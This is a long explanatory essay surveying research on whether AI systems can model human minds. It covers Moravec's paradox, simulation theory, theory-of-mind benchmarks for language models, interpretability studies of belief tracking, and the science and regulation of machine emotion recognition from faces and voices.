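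### Does more brain tissue mean a harder problem?

The amount of brain tissue people use for a task depends on how brains do the task. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which most people can't do in their heads but computers could do in the 1950s.

Vision is a better comparison with mentalising, because people do it effortlessly and nobody can fully state the rules. It also takes up a large part of the primate cortex. Computers were bad at recognising objects for decades, but their performance rose sharply around 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processors. Most of the scientific ideas behind this advance dated from the 1980s, according to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that disputes the popular idea that what is easy for people is hard for machines. The large visual cortex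 was a fair sign that vision takes a lot of computing, but object recognition stopped being a major obstacle once that computing was available.

The same could happen with modelling people. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, about as much as one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Moravec's estimate is at the bottom of this range. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a 30-year-old's brain has performed roughly 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Erdil judged in 2024 that leading AI systems already matched or exceeded the brain in computing power and had used far more data.

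So even if people used their entire brains to understand each other, the amount of computation would not put the skill out of machines' reach. This holds whatever the disputed link between brain size and group size turns out to be. Erdil infers that where people are still better, they must have better algorithms, but we can't judge from brain tissue how hard those algorithms are to find.

### Moravec's paradox

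In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could easily play checkers at an adult level but struggled to match a one-year-old at perception and movement, a contrast that became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that humans are so good at perception and movement because evolution had improved these skills for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was "a new trick" that people had not yet mastered.

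Erdil adds that evolution can't have stored such skills directly, because the genome is far too small to specify the connections in a brain. Evolution could only improve the brain's layout, its way of learning and its basic instincts. He therefore expects a skill to be hard for machines if it is old and contributed a lot to survival and reproduction. He thinks fluent chatbots arrived before capable robots because language is recent.

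Social interaction, which Moravec placed on the high peaks of his landscape as a single skill, includes abilities that evolved at very different times. Many primates follow another animal's gaze and react to threatening faces. Explicit reasoning about beliefs, such as working out what Anne knows about Sally's belief, probably evolved much more recently. It also develops later in childhood than some other ideas about minds (Saxe and Powell, 2006, *It's the thought that counts*). The two abilities also use different parts of the brain. Saxe et al. found that perceiving the movements of living things involved a different region from those that respond to thoughts.

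If Moravec's argument is right, machines should find it harder to tell where someone is looking than to reason about what Sally believes. Erdil does not draw this inference himself, but another of his suggestions supports it. He proposes that skills in which people differ widely have probably undergone less evolutionary improvement, so machines should acquire them earlier. People vary a good deal in how many nested beliefs they can follow, while almost everyone can see where someone is looking.

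Comparing machines' scores on written belief tests with their scores on videos of people offers a rough check of this prediction, but higher scores on the belief tests could have another cause. People have written far more about what others think and why than about exactly how an eyebrow moves, so a system trained mostly on text might do better with beliefs simply because it has seen more relevant examples.

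There are also good reasons to doubt the paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it properly. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind, so the tasks they do discuss make it seem that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

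The order in which machines gained these abilities doesn't fit Moravec's argument neatly either. Seeing is far older than language, but machines made their breakthrough in recognising objects about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. The argument is a reason to expect trouble with faces and gestures, but its record is too poor to be a guide to how long the trouble will last.

### Using one's own mind as the model

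To predict a friend's answer to "What is 17 times 4?", a person will probably work out 68 and assume the friend will say the same. They don't need a theory of how the friend does arithmetic. The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon afterwards, argued that people understand much of one another's behaviour in this way. On this view, called simulation theory, we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation and attribute our own reaction to them. The rival view is that people rely on general knowledge about how minds work.

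Simulation would save people a great deal of learning. Someone who has felt embarrassed doesn't need thousands of examples to predict that a colleague will dislike being corrected in public, but a machine without that experience might. If people mostly simulate, modelling them is harder for a machine in the sense that it takes more data, at least if the machine works very differently from a person.

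Simulation can also mislead. A machine that predicted people by working out what it would do in their place could fail as the self-trained Hanabi programs did when paired with unfamiliar partners. Milton's argument suggests that people make the same mistake with someone whose experience is unlike theirs.

But people can't rely on simulation alone. Someone who knows where the marble is has to set that knowledge aside to predict what Sally will do. A man who loves parties has to remember that his sister hates them before he plans her birthday. These corrections take knowledge about other people, which a machine can learn from the same kind of evidence people use. The argument from simulation shows that people start with a large advantage, but it doesn't rule out a machine catching up.

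### Does it take a body?

Mark Lee, a computer scientist at Aberystwyth University, goes further in *Why AI needs a physical body to reach its potential* (Lee, 2020), arguing that a machine would need a body to understand what people say about their experiences. People understand each other, he writes, by relating what they hear to their own experiences. To do the same, a machine would need a sense of self, including a point of view from a particular place, a map of its own body and a set of actions it can perform. Lee argues that a designer couldn't program this sense of self, because the result would be the designer's own point of view. The machine would have to learn it as infants do, by moving and handling things.

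Lee thinks robots that develop like children may one day understand people, and that only AI without a body has a "fundamental limitation". His objection to hand-written selves doesn't apply to systems that learn, unless they can learn what they need only through a body.

Reasoning about what others see may not require the experience of seeing. People blind from birth can reason about what others have seen. They learn, largely from what sighted people say and do, that seeing works at a distance and that walls and darkness prevent it. A program can also calculate what is visible from another person's position without having eyes, as the food-truck programs did.

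Lee's examples of what AI still lacked also include free-flowing conversation that takes account of what people mean. Language models without bodies now hold such conversations, though he could reply that they only imitate understanding. His argument is much stronger for shared experience than for prediction. If understanding someone's hunger means knowing how hunger feels, a body may well be necessary. But a system that only has to predict what a hungry person will do can learn a lot from text about how hunger affects behaviour.

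### Learning about people from what they write

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, explained in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) how a machine could learn about minds from text. Every document in a language model's training data comes from people with beliefs and goals. The model never observes these directly, but they affect what the writers say next, so a model that infers them can make better predictions.

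Suppose half of all restaurant reviewers were satisfied with their meal and half were disappointed. Of the disappointed reviewers, 30 percent mention a long wait, compared with 10 percent of the satisfied ones. After reading about a long wait, a model should therefore put the chance that the reviewer was disappointed at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent. If 80 percent of disappointed reviewers end with "We won't be back", whether or not they mention a wait, and no satisfied ones do, the chance of that ending rises from 40 percent to 60 percent.

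The calculation uses the review as evidence about the writer's mind, much as inverse planning uses a walk across campus. But a program could reach the same 60 percent by counting how often "We won't be back" follows a mention of a long wait, without representing the writer's disappointment. So predicting text doesn't necessarily require a model of the writer. But counting works only when the same combinations occur often enough. Real reviews complain about cold soup, rude waiters and many other things, and a model that represents the writer's opinion can apply what it learned from one complaint to the others. Training therefore strongly favours representing writers, though a language model may still use shortcuts where they work. Andreas surveyed experiments that found signs of such representations, even in the error-prone models of 2022.

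The argument from simulation is weaker for language models, because they learn to continue texts as people would, which makes them more like people than their construction suggests. A model can predict an angry customer's next sentence by generating one, which is close to what simulation theorists think people do.

The resemblance has limits. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compare a chatbot to an actor who could still play any of several characters. In their example, a game of twenty questions, the chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers yes or no until the player gives up. It then names an object that fits its answers, but if the player regenerates that last reply, it may name a different one. A person who plays honestly has one object in mind from the start. Keeping several possibilities open is still sensible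 when predicting strangers, because an observer usually can't tell what kind of person they are dealing with.

The reply applies only to the extent that people's minds affect what they write. That includes most of what they explain to each other, such as why a character in a novel lied or why a forum user thinks her landlord is cheating her. It includes much less of what they never put into words, such as the pause before "I'm fine" from which a friend can tell it isn't true. People who write little are also harder to learn about. A model that accurately predicts what an angry customer will write next may still answer him badly, because its developers trained its predictions and its replies in different ways.

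## Do language models pass tests of theory of mind?

If language models learn about people from text, they should do well on written tests of theory of mind. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether they do. The models discussed early in this dispute are now obsolete, but many of the objections raised then still apply to newer results.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, on computer-written variants of the Sally and Anne story. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-3 correctly answered 90 to 100 percent of the questions about where an object was or had been, but at most 60 percent of those about where someone would look for it or where one character thought another would look.

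On another test, about everyday motives and feelings, GPT-3 scored 55 percent, more than 30 points below people. It often mixed up the people in a story. In one story, Aubrey earned money by babysitting Tracy's children, and GPT-3 predicted that Tracy, rather than Aubrey, would want to save up for a vacation. Larger versions of the model did only slightly better than smaller ones, so Sap and colleagues doubted that size alone would solve the problem.

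A few months later, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 had to complete one sentence about what was in the bag and another about what Sam believed was in it. It gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 percent in the first and "chocolate" 99 percent in the second.

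*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) then altered the story so that Sam had no good reason to expect chocolate.

| Version of the story | What it tests | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Sam can't see inside and reads the label | Whether a belief can differ from the facts | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Whether people believe what they can see | 95% |
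| Sam cannot read | Whether a label informs someone who can't read it | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Whether people learn from what others tell them | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Whether people know what they have just done | 87% |

GPT-3.5's answers were inconsistent. In the version where Sam finds a transparent bag, it correctly favoured popcorn when completing a sentence about what she loves eating. Ullman had at first reported that the model got this wrong too, but he later traced the error to an extra space he had typed between two sentences.

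In another of his stories, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school, then leaves, and later both return. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 percent probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself. The model may instead have learned that people in such stories expect things to be where they aren't.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions correctly and then fails completely at 213 × 261. It scores above 99 percent, but it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

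However, not all of these failures came from poor reasoning about minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. The models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), reports that many of the errors on Ullman's stories disappear when the story spells out such implications. So a model may reason well enough about beliefs but know too little about transparent containers. It will still make wrong predictions about Sam, but these are weak evidence that minds are especially hard for models.

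### GPT-4 against people

Kosinski used stricter scoring in the version he published in 2024. To solve each of the 40 tasks, a model had to get eight related stories right, including some in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

In the same year, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on several kinds of test. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful because they don't know a relevant fact. Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, did better than people on the faux pas test.

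Follow-up tests showed that both faux pas results were misleading. Llama 2 tended to answer that the speaker hadn't known, whatever the story, and this was always the correct answer in the original test. GPT-4 could usually identify the more likely explanation but often didn't commit to it.

On a test called Hi-ToM, models did worse as the number of levels of nested belief rose. The next year, Winnie Street and colleagues tested longer chains of nested beliefs and found that GPT-4 performed at about the level of adults overall and better than them at the sixth order. People rarely use that many levels, so GPT-4's advantage there may come more from keeping track of complicated sentences than from social skill.

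### How a score can mislead

A model may have been trained on the test questions. GPT-4's training data probably included the stories from earlier studies, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. The same problem now affects Ullman's altered stories, which have been online since 2023. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that companies may keep updating their models with new test items. A newer model could then answer the transparent-bag question correctly without being any better at working out what people believe.

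A model can also pass a new story by using surface cues, as Llama 2 did with the faux pas. Kosinski argued that anyone who denies that a passing model has theory of mind must also question the tests psychologists use with children. Hu and colleagues disagree, and compare these tests to the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still work for children, who don't have such a program.

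They also think the two sides often mean different things by "theory of mind". Researchers who report success usually ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while those who report failure usually ask whether it reaches them in the same way. The answers matter more for judging how hard people are for machines to predict, as long as they stay right when the story changes.

A third problem is that researchers often don't know how well people would do on the altered stories. Ullman reported no human scores for his changes, which look trivial, but people also misread stories. Hu and colleagues add that stories designed to trip up a model may demand more general reasoning than the originals, in which case failing them isn't specifically a failure to model minds.

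ExploreToM (Melanie Sclar and colleagues, 2025) generates new stories to discourage memorisation and the use of surface cues. A language model first proposes characters, places and objects. A program then builds a plot from simple actions, such as leaving a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. Rules specify how each action changes what every character knows and what they believe about one another, so the program can calculate the right answer itself. The program searches for plots that a chosen model is likely to get wrong, and a language model turns these into ordinary prose.

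Because the plots are new, the model can't have memorised them. The search also favours plots in which the model's usual cues lead to the wrong answer, so a low score on the resulting stories doesn't measure how well the model does on ordinary ones.

### Forty-six kinds of test

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) broadened the range of tests by turning 46 kinds of psychological test into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The 22 models tested, all released since July 2023, answered each question five times with the four options in different orders, so that a preference for option A, say, couldn't raise a model's score. Llama 2 models scored between 45 and 55 percent. By late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80 percent.

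Most models scored mostly between 80 and 95 percent on questions about emotions, desires, and remarks that aren't meant literally. The average across all the models was above 90 percent on many of the questions of types that earlier collections had used, so these questions can hardly be used to distinguish one new model from another.

Scores were much lower on questions about what other people see. The median was about 20 percent, which is worse than guessing among four options. In a typical question, you stand at a table with a pencil and a mouse in the near row and a water bottle and an apple in the far row. How do the objects look to someone standing on the left side of the table? (The bottle and the pencil are closest to him, with the bottle on his left.)

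Tong and colleagues see this as an example of Moravec's paradox, since the models do poorly on a task that people find easy. But the table question is mostly geometry, and a person can answer it without thinking about anyone's beliefs. The models also had to give only the letter of the answer, with no reasoning, whereas a person can imagine walking around the table before answering. The result may therefore be better evidence about the models' spatial reasoning under these conditions than about their ability to model other minds.

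A better reason for concern is that GPT-5.1 scored only 62 percent on a test of judging whether people know something from what they have been able to see. Children usually master this before they understand that people can hide their feelings, yet GPT-5.1 scored 96 percent on hidden feelings. Pi and colleagues found a similar weakness in much older models, which didn't connect seeing into a bag with knowing what was in it. Writers seldom explain that people know what is in front of them, which may be why models that learn from text have trouble with it.

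GPT-5.1's overall score may be too high, because the researchers used GPT-5.1 to write most of the questions and draft answers. If a human annotator disagreed with its answer, the researchers reviewed the question and revised or dropped it. This removed errors, but may also have removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

Tong and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with how often two annotators chose the same answer, since no separate group of people took the test. The two figures were similar for most kinds of test. The annotators agreed on only 72 percent of the questions about second-order false beliefs before someone else settled the disagreements.

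### People and models on the same stories

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did test people in *CoMMET*. They based 591 illustrated stories on a booklet that psychologists use with children. A person or model reads part of a story, answers a question in their own words, often gets feedback, and then reads on. A story counts as correct only if every answer in it is right, so someone who gets 90 percent of individual questions right would complete only about 73 percent of three-question stories without a mistake.

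For 399 of the stories, the text contains everything needed to answer. The other 192 also require information from a picture. The table gives the percentage of stories completed correctly.

| | Text is enough, no pictures shown | Text is enough, pictures shown | Pictures needed, all stories | Pictures needed, perception | Pictures needed, intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 81 | 52 | 69 | 40 |
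| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93 | 92 | 63 | 61 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 88 | 54 | 54 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85 | 86 | 57 | 54 | 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56 | 56 | 35 | 41 | 10 |

When the text was enough, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did clearly better than the people. When the pictures mattered, the models did slightly better overall, but the people did better on stories about what someone could see or intended to do.

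The human scores are rough estimates because people took only part of the test. Many of their category scores are multiples of 12.5 percent, so each may be based on as few as eight answers. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the mistakes to adults overthinking children's stories or missing details. If larger samples confirm the result, machines have reached human level on written tests like these nearly thirty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

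One kind of story was hard for everyone. Leo tells his mother he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but she doesn't hear him over the noise in the shop. The race cars are sold out, so she buys a robot and tells him the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised to find the robot when he opens the bag, because he thought his mother had heard him and took her to mean that the robots had run out. Models often answered that Leo believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind, when he actually believed she did.

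People completed 25 percent of these stories correctly, with or without pictures. GPT-5.4 completed 57 percent with pictures and 48 percent without, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29 percent with pictures and 57 percent without. Chen and colleagues conclude from such mistakes that models don't have a robust theory of mind, though by the same standard the people they tested didn't have one either.

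Their picture stories are better evidence of a weakness in the models. In one, a small, a medium and a large cookie are in different parts of a kitchen, and the father can't see the large one. His daughter asks him for "the big cookie". Most models, including GPT-5.4 and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that he would pack the large one. The researchers then told the models that he had packed the medium one and asked why. The models' explanation was that the large one might be too big for a snack, which is reasonable but ignores the fact that he couldn't see it.

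The mistake could come from misjudging his line of sight in the drawing or from not considering it at all, and it's unclear from the story which weakness is responsible. The two are even harder to tell apart in tests on natural video, where a model also has to handle movement and changing faces.

### A tailor and a surgeon choose a word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced stories with a coordination game, so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising a familiar plot. Two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list without communicating. The game tests whether they can find a Schelling point, a choice that people can agree on without talking because it stands out.

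In one example, a tailor and a surgeon must choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what they know about each other, and the instructions tell both players who knows what:

- If each knows the other's job, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's job, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, and the tailor should realise this.
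- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either job.

The researchers tested 14 models on ten such pairs of jobs, using three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. When only one player did, most of the other models chose the expected word in about 20 to 30 percent of games. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word in about 6 percent of games, so these models weren't simply guessing. They usually failed because the player who knew more chose as if the other knew it too.

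The models did worst when neither player knew the other's job. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most failures happened because a player chose a word that suited its own job.

Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models can cope with the game, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only such model they tested. It had also written the word lists, so the associations between words and jobs came from the model itself. Each model played only with a copy of itself, which may make coordination easier, as it did for the Hanabi programs. Nobody has yet tested people on the game. The researchers expected the answer "bicycle", but two people might well choose "stitches" because it goes with more of the other words.

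### Does longer reasoning help?

Rocca and colleagues also compared the models' immediate answers with those they gave after reasoning step by step. Reasoning tended to reduce the number of games in which two copies agreed on a word for no good reason. It sometimes increased the number in which they agreed on the expected word, but only the most capable models clearly benefited. Weaker models often contradicted the instructions while they reasoned, for instance by assuming the other player had knowledge that the instructions had ruled out.

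In other games, the models correctly worked out who knew what but failed because they didn't use that knowledge when choosing a word. This is a failure of functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to another's mental states.

The newest models don't always do better on the older tests. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11,117 questions from nine existing collections. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, averaged 70.9 percent, while a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 71.6 percent. Luna scored higher on Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs (65 percent against 56), but lower on several other collections. On SimpleToM, which includes questions about what people will do given what they know, Luna scored 50 percent, no better than guessing between the two answers.

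It would be surprising if a model from 2023 understood people as well as one from 2026. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-3.5 also scored 78 percent on *CogToM*'s questions, which didn't exist when OpenAI trained it. The models had to answer with only an option's label, which may have hidden an advantage Luna would have had if it could reason before answering. Tong and colleagues found a clear improvement between 2023 and 2025, so this comparison needs repeating before anyone concludes that progress has stopped.

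### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a story, to see whether they contain a record of what each character believes. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues found that activations carried information about whether a belief in a story was true or false. The stories came from experiments that recorded the activity of single neurons in people.

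Finding such information doesn't show that the model uses it. A thermometer on the outside of an oven may track the temperature inside, but warming the thermometer won't cook the food. To find out whether a model uses a record of beliefs, researchers have to change that record and see whether the model's answers change.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true from a character's point of view and whether it was in fact true. The classifiers worked for both, so the model's activations distinguished to some extent between what had happened and what the character believed. When the researchers shifted the activations in the directions the classifiers had found, the model's scores on questions about beliefs changed considerably.

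Nikhil Prakash and colleagues worked out more of the procedure in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 short stories in which two characters each change the contents of a container and may or may not see what the other does. The model marks each character, container and content with a kind of internal label based on its order in the story. When asked what a character believes, the model uses these labels to look back and retrieve the right content. If the story states that one character can see the other, the model creates another label and uses it to add what the observer has seen to the observer's beliefs.

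The researchers tested each step by copying activations from one story into another. If the model uses a label to find particular content, swapping in another label should produce that label's answer, and in these experiments it did. Memorisation can't easily explain this result, because the model was combining facts about who did what and who saw it.

These experiments used very simple stories, and Llama 3 is now an old model. A procedure for tracking who saw a drink being poured may not help with Leo's surprise, where the model has to work out how he interpreted his mother's apology. It is also unclear whether people use a similar procedure, because psychologists still disagree about how much people rely on simulation.

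## Can machines read non-verbal cues that nobody can state as rules?

Readers of a false-belief story learn from the text who left the room, what was on the label and who could hear. In everyday life nobody announces these things, and people pick them up from faces, voices and movements, mostly without knowing how. Some philosophers have argued that a computer can't learn to do the same because it needs rules that nobody knows.

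### The argument from missing rules

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we recognise the moods of a human face but can say only vaguely what signs we go by. He concluded more generally that "we can know more than we can tell". He also described a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. People soon reacted to those syllables as if they expected a shock, though they couldn't say which syllables they were.

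Polanyi was writing about human knowledge, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned similar observations into an argument against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought people could in principle reduce chess to formal rules, but not everyday language. In his view, ordinary behaviour is orderly but doesn't come from following rules. Anyone who tries to write the rules down will need further rules for applying them in unusual situations, then rules for applying those, without end.

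Alan Turing had already answered a version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he called it the argument from informality of behaviour. Nobody can write rules that cover every situation a person might meet. Even rules for traffic lights would have to cover what a driver should do if a fault made red and green appear together. According to the argument, people can't be machines because only a machine has a complete set of rules.

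Turing replied that "rules" can mean two things. A rule of conduct is an instruction that someone can knowingly follow, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a regularity that holds whether or not anyone knows about it, such as that a man squeaks if you pinch him. People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey a complete set of laws of behaviour. Failing to find such laws doesn't show that there are none. For example, Turing had written a short program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its answers how it would respond to a new number.

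Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics but thought this didn't help programmers. Physical laws describe the brain in terms of energy and chemistry, not moods or faces, so a programmer would have to either simulate a whole brain or go back to looking for rules that people can't state.

### Learning from examples

Another option is to train a network on labelled faces. Training sets the internal numbers that determine the network's answer to any new face. These numbers amount to a law of behaviour in Turing's sense, although nobody wrote that law or can put it into words. Turing suggested educating a machine like a child, and remarked that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

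Polanyi also noticed that examples can convey what descriptions can't. He wrote that the police had a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, which a witness could use to assemble a good likeness of a face they couldn't describe.

Learning from examples seems to have worked for still photographs of faces. A 2026 paper in *Royal Society Open Science* reports near-human results on them. In tests with photographs, the correct answer is usually the emotion an actor was asked to pose or the one most viewers name. A machine that does well on these tests has learned to name facial expressions as people do, which is the kind of skill Polanyi used as his example.

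In a new 1992 introduction to his book, Dreyfus acknowledged that networks can learn without rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns. If all the smiling people in the training photographs are outdoors, a network may learn to detect sunlight instead of smiles. Dreyfus thought that a network would have to share our sense of which things are alike, and that this might require a body like ours and similar needs.

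More varied photographs would solve the sunlight problem, since some of the smiling people would be indoors. But more photographs won't help if the labels are wrong or the answer depends on something outside the picture. The remaining objections are therefore about the examples. People may disagree on the right label, a short clip may leave out the context, and there may be too few recordings of people interacting in person.

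### Does a face show what someone feels?

If developers label a million photographs of scowling people "angry", many of the labels will be wrong, because people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on whether people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether they make it only then, and whether this varies across cultures. They found that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but Barrett estimates that they do so in only about 30 percent of angry moments.

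Suppose a colleague is angry in 100 out of 1,000 meetings and scowls in 30 percent of those. He also scowls in 5 percent of the other 900, because he is thinking hard. That makes 30 angry scowls and 45 thoughtful ones, so when he scowls, there is only a 40 percent chance that he is angry.

Now suppose we count only meetings in which someone has just rejected his proposal, and he is angry in 600 out of 1,000 of them. If he scowls at the same rates as before, 180 of his scowls will be angry and 20 thoughtful, so the chance that a scowl means anger rises to 90 percent. His face looks the same in both cases, so a person or machine that sees only a cropped photograph can't tell which case it shows.

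People rely on context more than they realise. In a 2012 experiment by Hillel Aviezer and colleagues, people looked at photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. They could tell the winners from the losers by the players' bodies, but not by their faces alone. *VIBE* (2025), a paper about how well models interpret social scenes, cites research in which people read the same facial expression differently when the body's posture changed.

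The best evidence on the other side comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), in which Alan Cowen and colleagues used neural networks to analyse about six million online videos from 144 countries. One network identified 16 kinds of facial expression and others identified the context, such as a wedding, a sports event or fireworks. Each expression tended to appear in particular contexts, and about 70 percent of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world.

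This is hard to explain if faces have no regular connection with what is happening to people. But the study linked faces to situations and had no information about what anyone in the videos felt. The network had learned to name expressions from English speakers' judgements, so it could detect only the kinds of expression they distinguished. Even a clear pattern across six million videos may be little help in interpreting any one face. In the example, the colleague is six times as likely to scowl when angry, yet most of his scowls have nothing to do with anger.

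European lawmakers sided with the sceptics. Recital 44, in the introduction to the EU's AI Act, mentions "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. It lists their main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond closely to the criteria Barrett and her colleagues used. Since February 2025, the Act has banned, at work and in education, systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

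The ban does not show that machines are worse than people at reading non-verbal cues, because every shortcoming the recital lists also applies to a manager who thinks she can read her staff's faces. Another reason in the recital, that employers and schools have power over the people they would be watching, would hold even if the systems were accurate.

### When trained observers disagree

In *Social Signal Bench*, Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026) tried to get better labels by using trained observers and whole conversations. The observers marked ten signals, including interest, hesitation, confusion and scepticism, in recordings of online videos, sales calls and long video calls between two people. They worked from written definitions with examples of cues, but judged the overall impression instead of using a checklist. At least three observers rated each clip in the test.

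The observers often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.19 for interest, 0.23 for scepticism and 0.25 for stress, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ravi and colleagues think much of this disagreement reflects real ambiguity, so they kept it and gave each label a weight. If *n* observers mark a signal and their average confidence is *a*, the weight is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. Three observers with low confidence (0.33) give a weight of about 0.70, while one with high confidence (1) gives the full weight, even if the other two noticed nothing. This choice is debatable, but any other formula would also require a judgement about which observers to believe.

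A model's score, out of 100, depends on how many of the observers' signals it finds and how many of its own answers match theirs, with partial credit for near misses such as "confusion" for "uncertainty". The best general-purpose model on video, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 40.9. Individual trained observers averaged 38.9 on the same kind of test, which used a sample of the clips. When the labels showed no signal in a clip, these individual observers left it blank less than half the time.

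Ravi and colleagues decline to rank people against models on these figures. The original observers had seen the surrounding conversation, but the models and the observers who took the test saw only the clip, so some labels may be impossible to recover from it. The test also covered 313 clips for people and 2,372 for models. Still, trained people scored about as low as the models, so the models' low scores can't be evidence that they lack a skill most people have.

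The same study gives some support to learning from examples. Ravi and colleagues further trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on ten hours of video that observers had labelled and another nine and a half hours that a different model had labelled. Its score rose from about 20 to 44, above every general-purpose model they tested. It used both sound and picture, since its score fell to 22 without the sound and to 15 without the picture. However, some of the gain may come from learning these observers' habits, such as how readily they call someone confident. Most of the authors work at Interhuman AI, a company that develops this kind of system.

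### Friends, strangers and a robot with a tray

Some social questions have factual answers that don't depend on observers' opinions. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and AI models could tell if two people in a 20-second clip already knew each other or had just met. All the pairs were playing the same game, in which they discussed questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic did not reveal whether they knew each other. There were 48 pairs of each kind. Different groups of about 90 people read the transcripts, listened to the sound, or watched the video with sound, and 26 versions of AI models did at least one of these.

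| Percentage correct (guessing gives 50) | Transcript | Sound | Sound and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote of 25 to 35 people | 51.0 | 63.5 | 71.9 |
| Best model | 56.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

People learned nothing useful from the transcripts, something from the voices, and a little more from the picture. This supports Frey and Osborne's suggestion that people in a room give off information that text doesn't capture. People's reports of which cues they had used rarely predicted how well they did, which supports Polanyi. People who rated themselves as socially skilled did no better than others when they could hear or see the pair.

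On video, the best model did better than the average person. It got five fewer clips right than the majority vote, but with only 96 clips that gap is too small to be reliable. Picking the best of several models after the test also tends to overstate what machines can do, because the top scorer may just have been lucky. Most of the models scored close to chance. Only models from Google and Meta took the video test, and none of those that took both the audio and video tests clearly did better when they could see the pair as well as hear them. Girard and colleagues regard this failure to use visible behaviour as the main difference between models and people.

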